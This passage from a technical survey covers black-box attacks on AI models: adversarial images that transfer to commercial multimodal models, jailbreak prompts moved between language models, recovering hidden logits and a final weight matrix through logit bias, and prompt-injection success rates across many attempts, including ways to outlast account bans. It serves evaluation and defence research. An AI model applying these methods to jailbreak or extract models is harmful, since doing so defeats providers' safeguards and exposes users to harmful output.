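| M-Attack-V2 | 4 CLIP models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 97% |
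| IAU-FOA | 3 CLIP models and 2 others | GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 1,000 | 56–61% |
| IAU-FOA | 3 CLIP models and 2 others | Claude Opus 5 | 1,000 | 76% |
| IAU-FOA | 3 CLIP models and 2 others | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,000 | 81% |

In all three papers, the target model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scores how similar the descriptions are from 0 to 1. The two M-Attack papers count a score of 0.3 as a success, while Jia and colleagues require 0.5. The samples of 100 are small. M-Attack-V2 had success rates of 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra in different parts of its paper, with what appear to be the same settings.

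Smaller perturbations transfer much less often. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 82% when ε was reduced to 8/255, and to 26% at 4/255. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images against three GPT-6 models at 8/255, and on at most 20% at 4/255.

The choice of surrogates can matter even more. Zhao and colleagues tested different pairs of surrogates against Claude 3.7. Attacks built with two DINOv2 models, which learn from images without text, succeeded 5% of the time, while attacks built with two CLIP models that divide images into large patches succeeded 70% of the time. On GPT-4o, the DINOv2 pair did better, with 91% success compared with 79% for the CLIP pair. An evaluator who tried only the DINOv2 pair would have concluded that Claude 3.7 resisted transfer attacks.

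Using more surrogates usually helps, up to a point. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o succeeded roughly 13% to 16% of the time with one surrogate, 41% with two and 45% with four. The same paper's attack succeeded roughly 82% of the time on a CLIP image encoder, but 39% to 45% on two encoders of other kinds.

Attackers can also reuse one perturbation across many images. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation that made GPT-4o identify a chosen target in 61.7% of images it hadn't been optimized on. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success rates above 40% for attacks that used one CLIP surrogate against the image search services of Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD.

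Images that jailbreak a model transfer less easily than images that make it give a false description. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models and found no image that worked broadly on models it wasn't optimized for. Gupta and colleagues suggest that in many such models an image acts much like a change to the model's internal representation, and such changes seldom transfer. This may also explain why false descriptions transfer more easily. Different image encoders represent a dog in largely similar ways, but a jailbreak image has to control the language model through a connection that differs from model to model.

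### Jailbreak prompts between language models

Text jailbreaks transfer between models, but very unevenly. Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. They measured how similar two models were by how often they agreed on which harmless prompts were most alike. A prompt's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other when the two models were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

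Newer commercial models have resisted many prepared prompts that worked on older models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimized a text string on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but did much worse on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a similar attack succeeded on a single try 88% of the time against GPT-3.5, 11% against GPT-4o and 1.7% against Claude Sonnet 4. The best attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) succeeded 46.7% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 18.7% on GPT-5, where most other methods scored zero. Often the model had begun a harmful answer before a separate filter stopped it, so some of the failures were due to the filter rather than the model.

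A newer model can be more vulnerable to transferred attacks than its predecessor. When *PHANTOM* (2026) replayed a fixed set of attacks combining images and text, 8% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Opus 4.7. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 prompts that had fully succeeded on gpt-oss-120B, a large open model, and sent them unchanged to Gemini 3 Flash. With gpt-oss-120B also serving as the judge, 70% of them scored at least 4 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5, and 22.5% scored 5. Prompts found on smaller models worked less well on large ones, so attackers have reason to use the largest open model they can run.

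### Surrogates that guide a few queries

Hybrid attacks take a direction from the surrogate and use queries to correct it. A rough calculation shows how much this can save. Averaging over n random directions gives a gradient estimate whose squared cosine similarity with the true gradient is about n/d, where d is the number of colour values. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the target's. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, matching that with random directions would take

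n = 0.1² × 150,528 ≈ 1,505

directions, or about 3,000 two-sided queries. The surrogate provides it without any.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) applies the idea to label-only attacks. Five surrogates trained on ImageNet improved an attack on CLIP, even though CLIP was trained in an entirely different way. Using more surrogates helped more. A surrogate that is too different from the target for a pure transfer attack can therefore still reduce the number of queries needed. The 2022 attack on Google's service with 20 surrogates also combined transfer with queries.

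### A budget of one query

If a prepared input succeeds with probability 0.3, a service that allows each customer one query still has a 30% error rate under attack, and only refusing the query would lower it. A detector that looks for similar queries would not flag the attack, because it consists of a single request that looks ordinary.

The attacker can also prepare several versions of each adversarial image. If each version succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five will work 83% of the time if their successes are independent, but only 30% of the time if they all fail on the same images. The real rate is probably in between, because the versions exploit similar patterns.

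Penalties for flagged queries do little to change this. An attacker who needs to get any one image past a filter, and switches to a new image after each failure, makes 3.3 submissions per success on average, of which 2.3 are flagged. If the service bans an account after seven flags, each account yields about three successes, whereas RayS would use up 35 accounts for a single success.

A test that omits transfer attacks can therefore give a weak defence a high score, as figures from *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) show. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under a Square attack with 1,000 queries and under the most successful of 264 transfer attacks.

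| Network | Square attack | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2% | 0% |
| Undefended, with input noise of 0.02 | 66.2% | – |
| Adversarially trained | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 8.8% | 88.6% |
| PubDef, with input noise of 0.02 | 79.8% | – |

Adding a small amount of noise to an ordinary network probably does little against transfer attacks, although it works about as well as adversarial training against the query attack. The noise disrupts comparisons between replies, and a transfer attack makes no such comparisons. Without the noise, the same network gets every image wrong under the best transfer attack. In related tests by Jia and colleagues, six methods of cleaning the image, such as compression and blurring, still left their attack with an average success rate of 59% to 80% on commercial models, down from 85.5%, even though the attack had not been adapted to any of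 them.

### Training against public surrogates

PubDef trains a model to resist attackers who use public models. The defender generates adversarial examples on a few of these public models and trains the target to classify them correctly. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice of examples as a game in which the attacker picks a public model as a surrogate, along with an attack method. Training a separate network for each of four surrogates and choosing among the networks at random gave 73% accuracy when both sides played their best strategies. A single network trained against all four surrogates kept over 90% accuracy against each.

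Three or four surrogates were enough if they had been trained in different ways, such as ordinary training, adversarial training and training on corrupted images. The defended networks were tested against 24 public models and 11 attack methods, most of which they had not been trained against.

| ImageNet network | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under the best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
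| Undefended | 80.4% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef still leaves the model with adversarial examples. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, and the Square attack reduced it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 when the service added no noise, so Sitawarin and colleagues propose combining PubDef with secret weights and defences against query attacks. They tested only ℓ∞ perturbations and assumed that attackers can't train surrogates. PubDef might therefore fail against an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's replies, as Papernot and colleagues did.

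*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a defense for language models that relies on transfer. Small models answer each prompt first, and the service treats a harmful answer as a warning before it runs the large model. In one example, the same jailbreak worked on a model with 70 billion parameters and on one with 125 million. A prompt that works only on the large model would still get through, and an attacker with copies of the small models could search for one.

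## Log-probabilities and logit bias in language model APIs

Language models, like image classifiers, compute scores that can guide an attacker. Companies sell access to these models through APIs, interfaces that let customers' programs send prompts. Some APIs have let customers see and change the scores. In 2024, researchers used these features to recover hidden details of commercial models, and providers have since restricted the features.

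### Scores for the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 of them. At each step, the model computes a score called a logit for every token, and turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The model then usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability pᵢ, so it is 0 for a token with a 100% chance and about −2.3 for one with a 10% chance. APIs that return log-probabilities give them for only the few most likely tokens.

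Logit bias is a number that the customer adds to a token's logit before the model picks the next token. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. A value near −100 effectively bans the token, and one near 100 forces the model to choose it.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to begin its reply with a word of agreement, which has a one in 100,000 chance of happening with the current prompt. A new wording raises the chance to one in 10,000. The model still refuses almost every time, so an attacker who sees only text would need tens of thousands of replies to each prompt to notice the improvement. An attacker who sees log-probabilities can measure the rise, from −11.5 to −9.2, with one query per prompt. Such an unlikely token would normally be missing from the short list of log-probabilities the API returns, but logit bias can put it there.

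### How a bias uncovers a hidden score

Suppose the API returns log-probabilities for the top five tokens, and R is the most likely one. The attacker adds a large bias B to some other token i, which lifts it into the top five next to R. The bias changes every probability, but softmax divides them all by the same total, and this total cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from the other. If the API now reports yᵢ and y_R, the original gap between the logits was

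zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

For example, if B is 20 and the API reports −0.1 for token i and −2.6 for R, the gap between their original logits is 2.5 − 20 = −17.5, so token i was about 40 million times less likely than R without the bias. One query can bias four tokens at once, so 25,000 queries recover all 100,000 logits for one prompt, up to a shared constant.

Hiding the log-probabilities slows this down but does not prevent it. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the attacker can raise the bias on token i until the model chooses it instead of R. The bias at which the choice flips equals the gap between the two tokens' logits, and the attacker can find it by bisection, much as label-only attackers find a decision boundary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues measured several such methods in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

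| Information in the reply | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | lift four tokens per query | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only | bias one token by −1 and measure the effect | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only | bisect one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Text only | bias many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The last method recovers almost five bits per query because the reply shows which of many biased tokens scored highest, whereas a bisection query has only two possible outcomes.

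### What researchers recovered in 2024

In its last step, a typical language model multiplies h numbers computed from the prompt by a matrix W, which has one row per token, to produce the logits. The hidden dimension h is usually a few thousand, far smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If h were 2, every list of 100,000 logits would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. An attacker can therefore find h by collecting logits for many random prompts and counting how many of the lists are linearly independent.

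Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They also recovered W for two of them, apart from an h × h matrix that the outputs can't determine.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
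| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finding ada's dimension took up to two million queries but cost only a dollar, because OpenAI charged by the token and each query was a few tokens long. At Google's 2019 price for image labels, two million queries would have cost $3,000.

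Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The number of linearly independent lists levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted replies would inflate the count.

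They also had to deal with accidental noise, because the same query to OpenAI's API could return any of several slightly different sets of scores. The noise did not stop the attack, but they estimated that sorting out these sets would raise the number of calls for one full list about fivefold, from 25,000 to 133,000.

Neither attack gives white-box access. W is only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it. The methods described earlier for extracting whole networks work only on much smaller models.

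### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues privately reported the attack. The paper says the changes prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but doesn't describe each one. It recommends forbidding customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI had imposed a similar rule in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt. That combination had revealed the log-probabilities of the prompt's own tokens.

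Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the remaining cost to protect its models. They objected that the cost falls once anyone has collected h independent lists, because every later list is a combination of those. An attacker can then work out a full list from only about h of its logits, which takes about 800 calls instead of 20,000 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. The first attacker can also share the collected lists with others.

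In 2026, access to log-probabilities and logit bias depends on the model. OpenAI's developer reference, *Create chat completion*, still defines both but says that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. OpenAI's example reply from GPT-6.2 Astra has no log-probabilities, but the example request doesn't ask for any, so it doesn't show whether the model can return them.

Support for log-probabilities varied by model in developers' tests. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but requests for several alternative tokens often failed. A request for 20 alternatives later worked on GPT-5.4. The original GPT-5 models rejected requests for log-probabilities with a message that reasoning models don't support them. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that the chat version of GPT-5 accepted logit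 bias but not log-probabilities. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* reports that the older GPT-4.1 nano accepted a request for 20 alternatives.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI allowed log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off. EvoLink, a reseller, says customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. If the same rule applies, that model returns no log-probabilities.

Other companies' references still list both features. Microsoft's did in March 2026, with the same bias range as OpenAI's, and Weights & Biases listed them for its own API in May. A listed parameter may not work with every model.

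### Measured queries and leaked bits

Hiding scores also matters for jailbreaks, which don't require knowing a model's hidden dimension. Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin measured the effect in *Bits Leaked per Query*. They tried to jailbreak GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. On the OLMo and Llama models, they also tried to extract a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and to recover articles that they had made the model unlearn.

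They compared three attacks:

- Paraphrasing asks for new wordings of the same request until one works, and ignores the content of earlier replies.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal.
- GCG adds a string of tokens to the prompt and changes one token at a time, keeping the choice that most favours words of acceptance over words of refusal.

PAIR and GCG, which use feedback, needed roughly a thousand queries with text alone. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Logits helped partly because GCG uses token probabilities, which the attacker had to estimate by sampling replies when the API returned only text.

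The researchers stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, and the paper doesn't explain how its averages treat attacks that hadn't succeeded by then. If the averages leave those attacks out or count them as 2,000 queries, the text-only figure is too low. The paper's conclusion says that the median jailbreak took "thousands of queries" without the extra information, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. The paper also says that the GCG attacker tested every candidate token at each position, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 2,000 queries would not cover a single position. The list of candidates must have been much shorter, or the count must have left out some queries.

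Kaneko and Baldwin then compared the number of queries (N) with the bits of information that each reply leaked about the attacker's target (I). On a plot of log N against log I, a slope of −1 means that doubling the leaked information halves the number of queries. For the two attacks that use feedback, the fitted slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 across the seven models. For paraphrasing, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, as expected of an attack that ignores the extra information.

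The researchers could not observe I directly, so they estimated it by training additional layers on RoBERTa, a small language model. They used three methods, each designed to estimate a lower bound on I, and took the highest result. The true leakage may therefore be larger, and if it is, a provider relying on these estimates would overestimate how many queries an attack needs.

The definition of I may also produce part of the pattern. For jailbreaks, the target is a flag that records whether the attack succeeded. A reply can't carry more information about the flag than the flag's entropy, or uncertainty. That entropy is 0.011 bits if one query in 1,000 succeeds and 0.21 bits if one in 30 does. Attacks that rarely succeed therefore tend to have a low I and a high N, even if the attacker learns nothing from the replies. The nearly flat slopes for paraphrasing suggest that this isn't the whole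 explanation.

### An error in the lower bound

The paper also states a theorem. Let T be a hidden property that the attacker wants to learn, ε the acceptable probability of getting it wrong, and I the most information that one reply can carry about T. The theorem says that every attacker needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. A simple example contradicts it. Suppose T is the result of a fair coin toss and the model's reply states it correctly. The reply reveals one full bit, so I = 1, and a single query leaves no chance of error. But for ε = 0.001, the formula gives log₂(1,000), or about 10 queries.

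The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of error to the information received. For a fair bit and an error of at most ε, below one half, it gives

h(ε) ≥ 1 − N·I,

where h(ε) = −ε·log₂ ε − (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε) is the binary entropy. The paper observes that h(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε), which is true, and concludes that N·I is at least log₂(1/ε), which does not follow. Fano's inequality gives only

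N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I.

For ε = 0.001, the numerator is 0.99 instead of 9.97, so the valid bound is about a tenth of the claimed one. As ε shrinks, the claimed bound grows without limit, while the valid one never exceeds 1/I.

To make the comparison more realistic, we can assume that replies are noisy. Each reply gives the correct bit with some fixed probability, independently of the others, and the attacker takes a majority vote. The table shows how many queries the attacker needs for an error probability of at most 0.001.

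| Chance that a reply is right | I, in bits | Claimed minimum | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Queries actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 | 2 | 9 |
| 55% | 0.007 | about 1,380 | 137 | about 950 |

The claimed minimum is too high in every row. Fano's inequality is correct, but its bound is far too low when replies are noisy, because the attacker needs many replies to cancel out the errors. A logarithm of 1/ε belongs in an estimate for noisy replies, but it isn't a lower bound for every kind of reply. A provider that used the claimed formula to set a query limit would overestimate its protection.

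The formula is safer for long secrets. If T is one of K equally likely strings, Fano's inequality gives

N ≥ [(1 − ε)·log₂ K − 1] / I.

With 2¹⁰⁰ possible system prompts and ε = 0.001, this is about 99/I, well above the claimed 10/I. At that ε, the claimed bound holds whenever there are more than about 2,000 equally likely strings, but it fails for a jailbreak's success flag, which has only two values. The theorem is also about learning a hidden fact, while a jailbreaker has to find a prompt that works and can be certain that a model has a weakness without having found one.

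The 2025 NeurIPS conference version of *Bits Leaked per Query* contains the same theorem and proof, and no corrected version appears to exist. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' own university, repeats the formula. *Spore* (2026) uses it to analyse an attack that extracts private information from language models.

The error doesn't affect the measured query counts, which don't depend on the theorem. The slope near −1 doesn't support the theorem, because any formula with a constant divided by I has that slope, including the correct one. All the measured attacks took more queries than the claimed minimum, but inefficient attacks would do so even if the minimum were wrong.

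### What customers lose

Logit bias has ordinary uses. OpenAI gives the example of banning the word "time" so that a story beginning "Once upon a" continues differently. Developers also use it to restrict replies to a fixed format or to imitate the effect of further training. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would keep some of these uses and stop their attack.

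The other proposed defenses also have drawbacks. Adding enough noise to the logits would stop the attack but could make the model less useful. A cap on the number of biased queries per prompt would work against Sybil accounts only with a shared record of all customers' prompts, which creates a privacy risk.

Developers use log-probabilities to diagnose a model's behaviour, for example to see how close it came to giving a different answer. Outsiders can also use them to check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues point out that each model's logits lie in their own h-dimensional space, which can identify the model like a signature. If a service's scores change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. The same test can expose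 a company that sells someone else's open model as its own, though the company could evade it by retraining the model slightly.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm from revealing a model's hidden dimension. That is reasonable, since Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences from the theft of one layer. The tenfold saving in jailbreak queries is a better reason to withhold log-probabilities, but only if the provider also hides the model's reasoning, which helped attackers even more in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests. A provider could instead give full scores only to approved auditors, but they would then need its permission to check its models.

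## Jailbreak success as attempts accumulate

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. Attackers can also change the prompt after each refusal. The success rate therefore depends on the number of attempts, as it does for attacks on image classifiers.

### What to count

An automated jailbreak attack can use up four things:

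- target calls, which are replies from the model under attack;
- attacker calls, which are replies from a second model that writes the prompts;
- judge calls, in which a model decides whether a reply was harmful;
- turns, the messages exchanged within one conversation.

A provider can see and limit only the calls to its own model. Attackers can run any other models they use on their own hardware. Attempts are harder to define in multi-turn attacks, because a ten-turn conversation takes ten calls to the target but may be a single attempt. In one of Anthropic's tests, the attacker gets 400 calls and can rewind the conversation to try something else.

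*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol, Fair-ASR, that gives every attack the same number of target calls per request, B. Every reply counts as a call, including refusals and replies blocked by a filter, and ten replies returned together count as ten calls. The attack stops at the first reply that the judge accepts. The main metric, ASR@B, is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B calls. The average number of calls includes each failure as B calls, so an attack can't look efficient by succeeding only on easy requests.

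They record attacker calls separately. Their protocol does not yet cover multi-turn conversations, and it leaves out prompt length and the human effort of writing prompts.

### Rankings under equal budgets

He and colleagues re-tested 11 published attacks. The table gives average success rates for five of them on 100 harmful requests. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. Best-of-N uses repeated random sampling, while the other four use an attacker model.

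| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

PAIR is slightly ahead of Best-of-N at five calls but 24 points behind at 100. Comparing methods at unequal budgets can also hide a consistent difference. TAP beats PAIR at every budget in the table, but PAIR would look stronger if its result at 100 calls were compared with TAP's at 10.

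ReNeLLM's lead depends partly on counting only target calls. On the smaller Llama model, it succeeded on 60% of requests with a budget of one target call, but made about 17 attacker calls per request. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls to reach the same success rate, but made about 7 attacker calls per request. A limit on target calls would therefore hinder PAIR much more than ReNeLLM.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B. One attack led another by 32 points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

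### From one attempt to many

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%. But tasks differ in difficulty, and the average of p over tasks does not determine how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. The next table shows four sets of tasks with the same average p of 1%.

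| Success rates of the tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every task | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Spread smoothly, with most below 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2% for half the tasks, 0% for the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% for one task in 100, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Putting the average into the formula gives the first row, which is the highest possible curve for that average. Raising p adds less to the chance of success when p is already high, so unequal rates always lower the overall chance. The first three rows are almost the same at ten attempts, so a short test can't show which of them describes a model.

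The second row uses a beta distribution, which leaves 99/(99 + k) of the tasks unbroken after k attempts. Breaking 99% of the tasks would take about 9,800 attempts, compared with about 460 if every task had a rate of 1%.

Earlier studies of repeated sampling reported that success follows a power law in the number of attempts, and one used a beta distribution to extrapolate from a hundred samples to a thousand. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law, and attributes the faster rise that others saw at large budgets to the limited size of their test sets. Once an attack has broken every task in a finite set except the hardest, the rest of the curve depends on that task alone. Extrapolation therefore depends on the hardest tasks, which are the ones a short test reveals least about.

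Repeated sampling can succeed even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 replies, a judge based on the Qwen3 model found at least one success for half of the requests. A single-attempt test with no successes in 50 requests is weak evidence of safety, because the average success rate could still be as high as 6%.

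### Curves for commercial models

He and colleagues also built a new attack and ran it on three commercial models, with up to 20 calls per request. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested another new attack on smaller commercial models. Each study used 100 requests, though not the same ones. The HarmBench judge is a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers.

| Target | Judge | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls | 40 calls | Measured by |
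|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | – | – | – | 85% | – | He and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | – | – | – | 80% | – | He and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | – | – | – | 46% | – | He and colleagues |
| Average of these three | GPT-4o | 19% | 46% | 60% | 70% | – | He and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench | – | – | 78% | – | – | Tan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | HarmBench | – | – | 66% | – | – | Tan and colleagues |
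| Claude Haiku 5.5 | HarmBench | – | 14% | 19% | – | 31% | Tan and colleagues |

The Haiku curve rises much more slowly than the formula predicts for equally difficult requests. If 14% of requests succeed within five calls, the formula predicts 70% within 40. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, because even a true rate of 8% at five calls would imply 49% at 40. The requests left after the early successes were probably harder, and later attempts may have repeated earlier failures. The slow rise doesn't show that the curve levels off at 31%.

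Jailbreak success depends on the choice of attack as well as the query budget. ReNeLLM, which almost always succeeded on the older models, had an average success rate of 35% at 20 calls on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 7% for Best-of-N.

Attacks also differ in how many of their calls a filter blocks. In He and colleagues' test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, their attack made 1,580 calls. The service's filter blocked 40% of them, or about 14 for each request on which the attack succeeded. A simpler version succeeded on 57% of requests, with about three blocked calls per success. If a provider suspends accounts for blocked calls, the simpler version would lose far fewer accounts.

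### Attempts in Anthropic's system cards

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests that Anthropic published when it released the model, gives success rates for prompt injection by number of attempts. In prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

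The security company Gray Swan ran a test with 1,804 attacks that it had collected in public competitions and that had already worked on several models. It measured how often at least one of k attempts succeeded.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

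Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security. It also reports tests with stronger attackers.

The next table compares how many scenarios had at least one successful attack with how many the formula would predict if all scenarios were equally hard. Gray Swan trained the attackers for coding and computer use on the test scenarios themselves. The browser test used attacks developed against an older Claude model. All the models had extended reasoning turned on, and Anthropic had turned off its additional detectors for injected instructions.

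| Task | Model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 5 | 200 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Computer use | Claude Fable 5 | 200 | 2.5% | 6 of 14 | 14 |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |
| Web browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |

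The formula predicts too many broken scenarios in every row because successes cluster in certain scenarios. For example, all five successful attempts on Opus 5 in the computer-use test were in the same scenario.

A safeguard that stops most attempts may protect few scenarios from a persistent attacker. Against a stronger coding attacker, Anthropic's detectors cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker broke 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the detectors. For Opus 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 91% to 18%, and the attacker broke all 40 scenarios with or without the detectors.

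Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because real attackers usually don't know the exact scenario, and they risk detection with every attempt. The Fable 5.1 results also partly describe the older Claude Opus 4.8. A safety filter sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model.

An earlier system card shows the same flattening. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 98% within 20 attempts. Safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%.

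### Errors by automatic judges

Most jailbreak studies use a program or another model to decide which attempts succeeded. If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of harmless replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

This is the jailbreak formula with f in place of p. If the judge errs 1% of the time, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 39.5% of requests within 50 attempts and 63% within 100. Real errors probably cluster on certain kinds of reply, which would lower these figures.

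A judge's reported successes also become less reliable when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge recognizes 97% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About 1% of its reported successes are false if half of all replies are harmful, but about 91% are false if only one reply in 1,000 is harmful.

The measured error rates of jailbreak judges vary widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human verdicts on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were not harmful. It therefore counted about 17% more successes than the human reviewers. Three general-purpose models used as judges made fewer false reports in most cases, but flagged only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. In *JailMeter* (2026), one published judging method detected 98.6% of successful jailbreaks but reported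 about 3.4 times as many successes as there were.

The choice of judge can even reverse how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models. One attack ranked first, with 96% success, when they counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but last, with 2.7%, when Qwen3 judged whether the reply answered the request. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies selected for that attack only restated the request. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) likewise finds that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

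Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with unchanged requests shows how far judges can disagree after 100 attempts:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 | 50% |
| Informal human review | about 42% |

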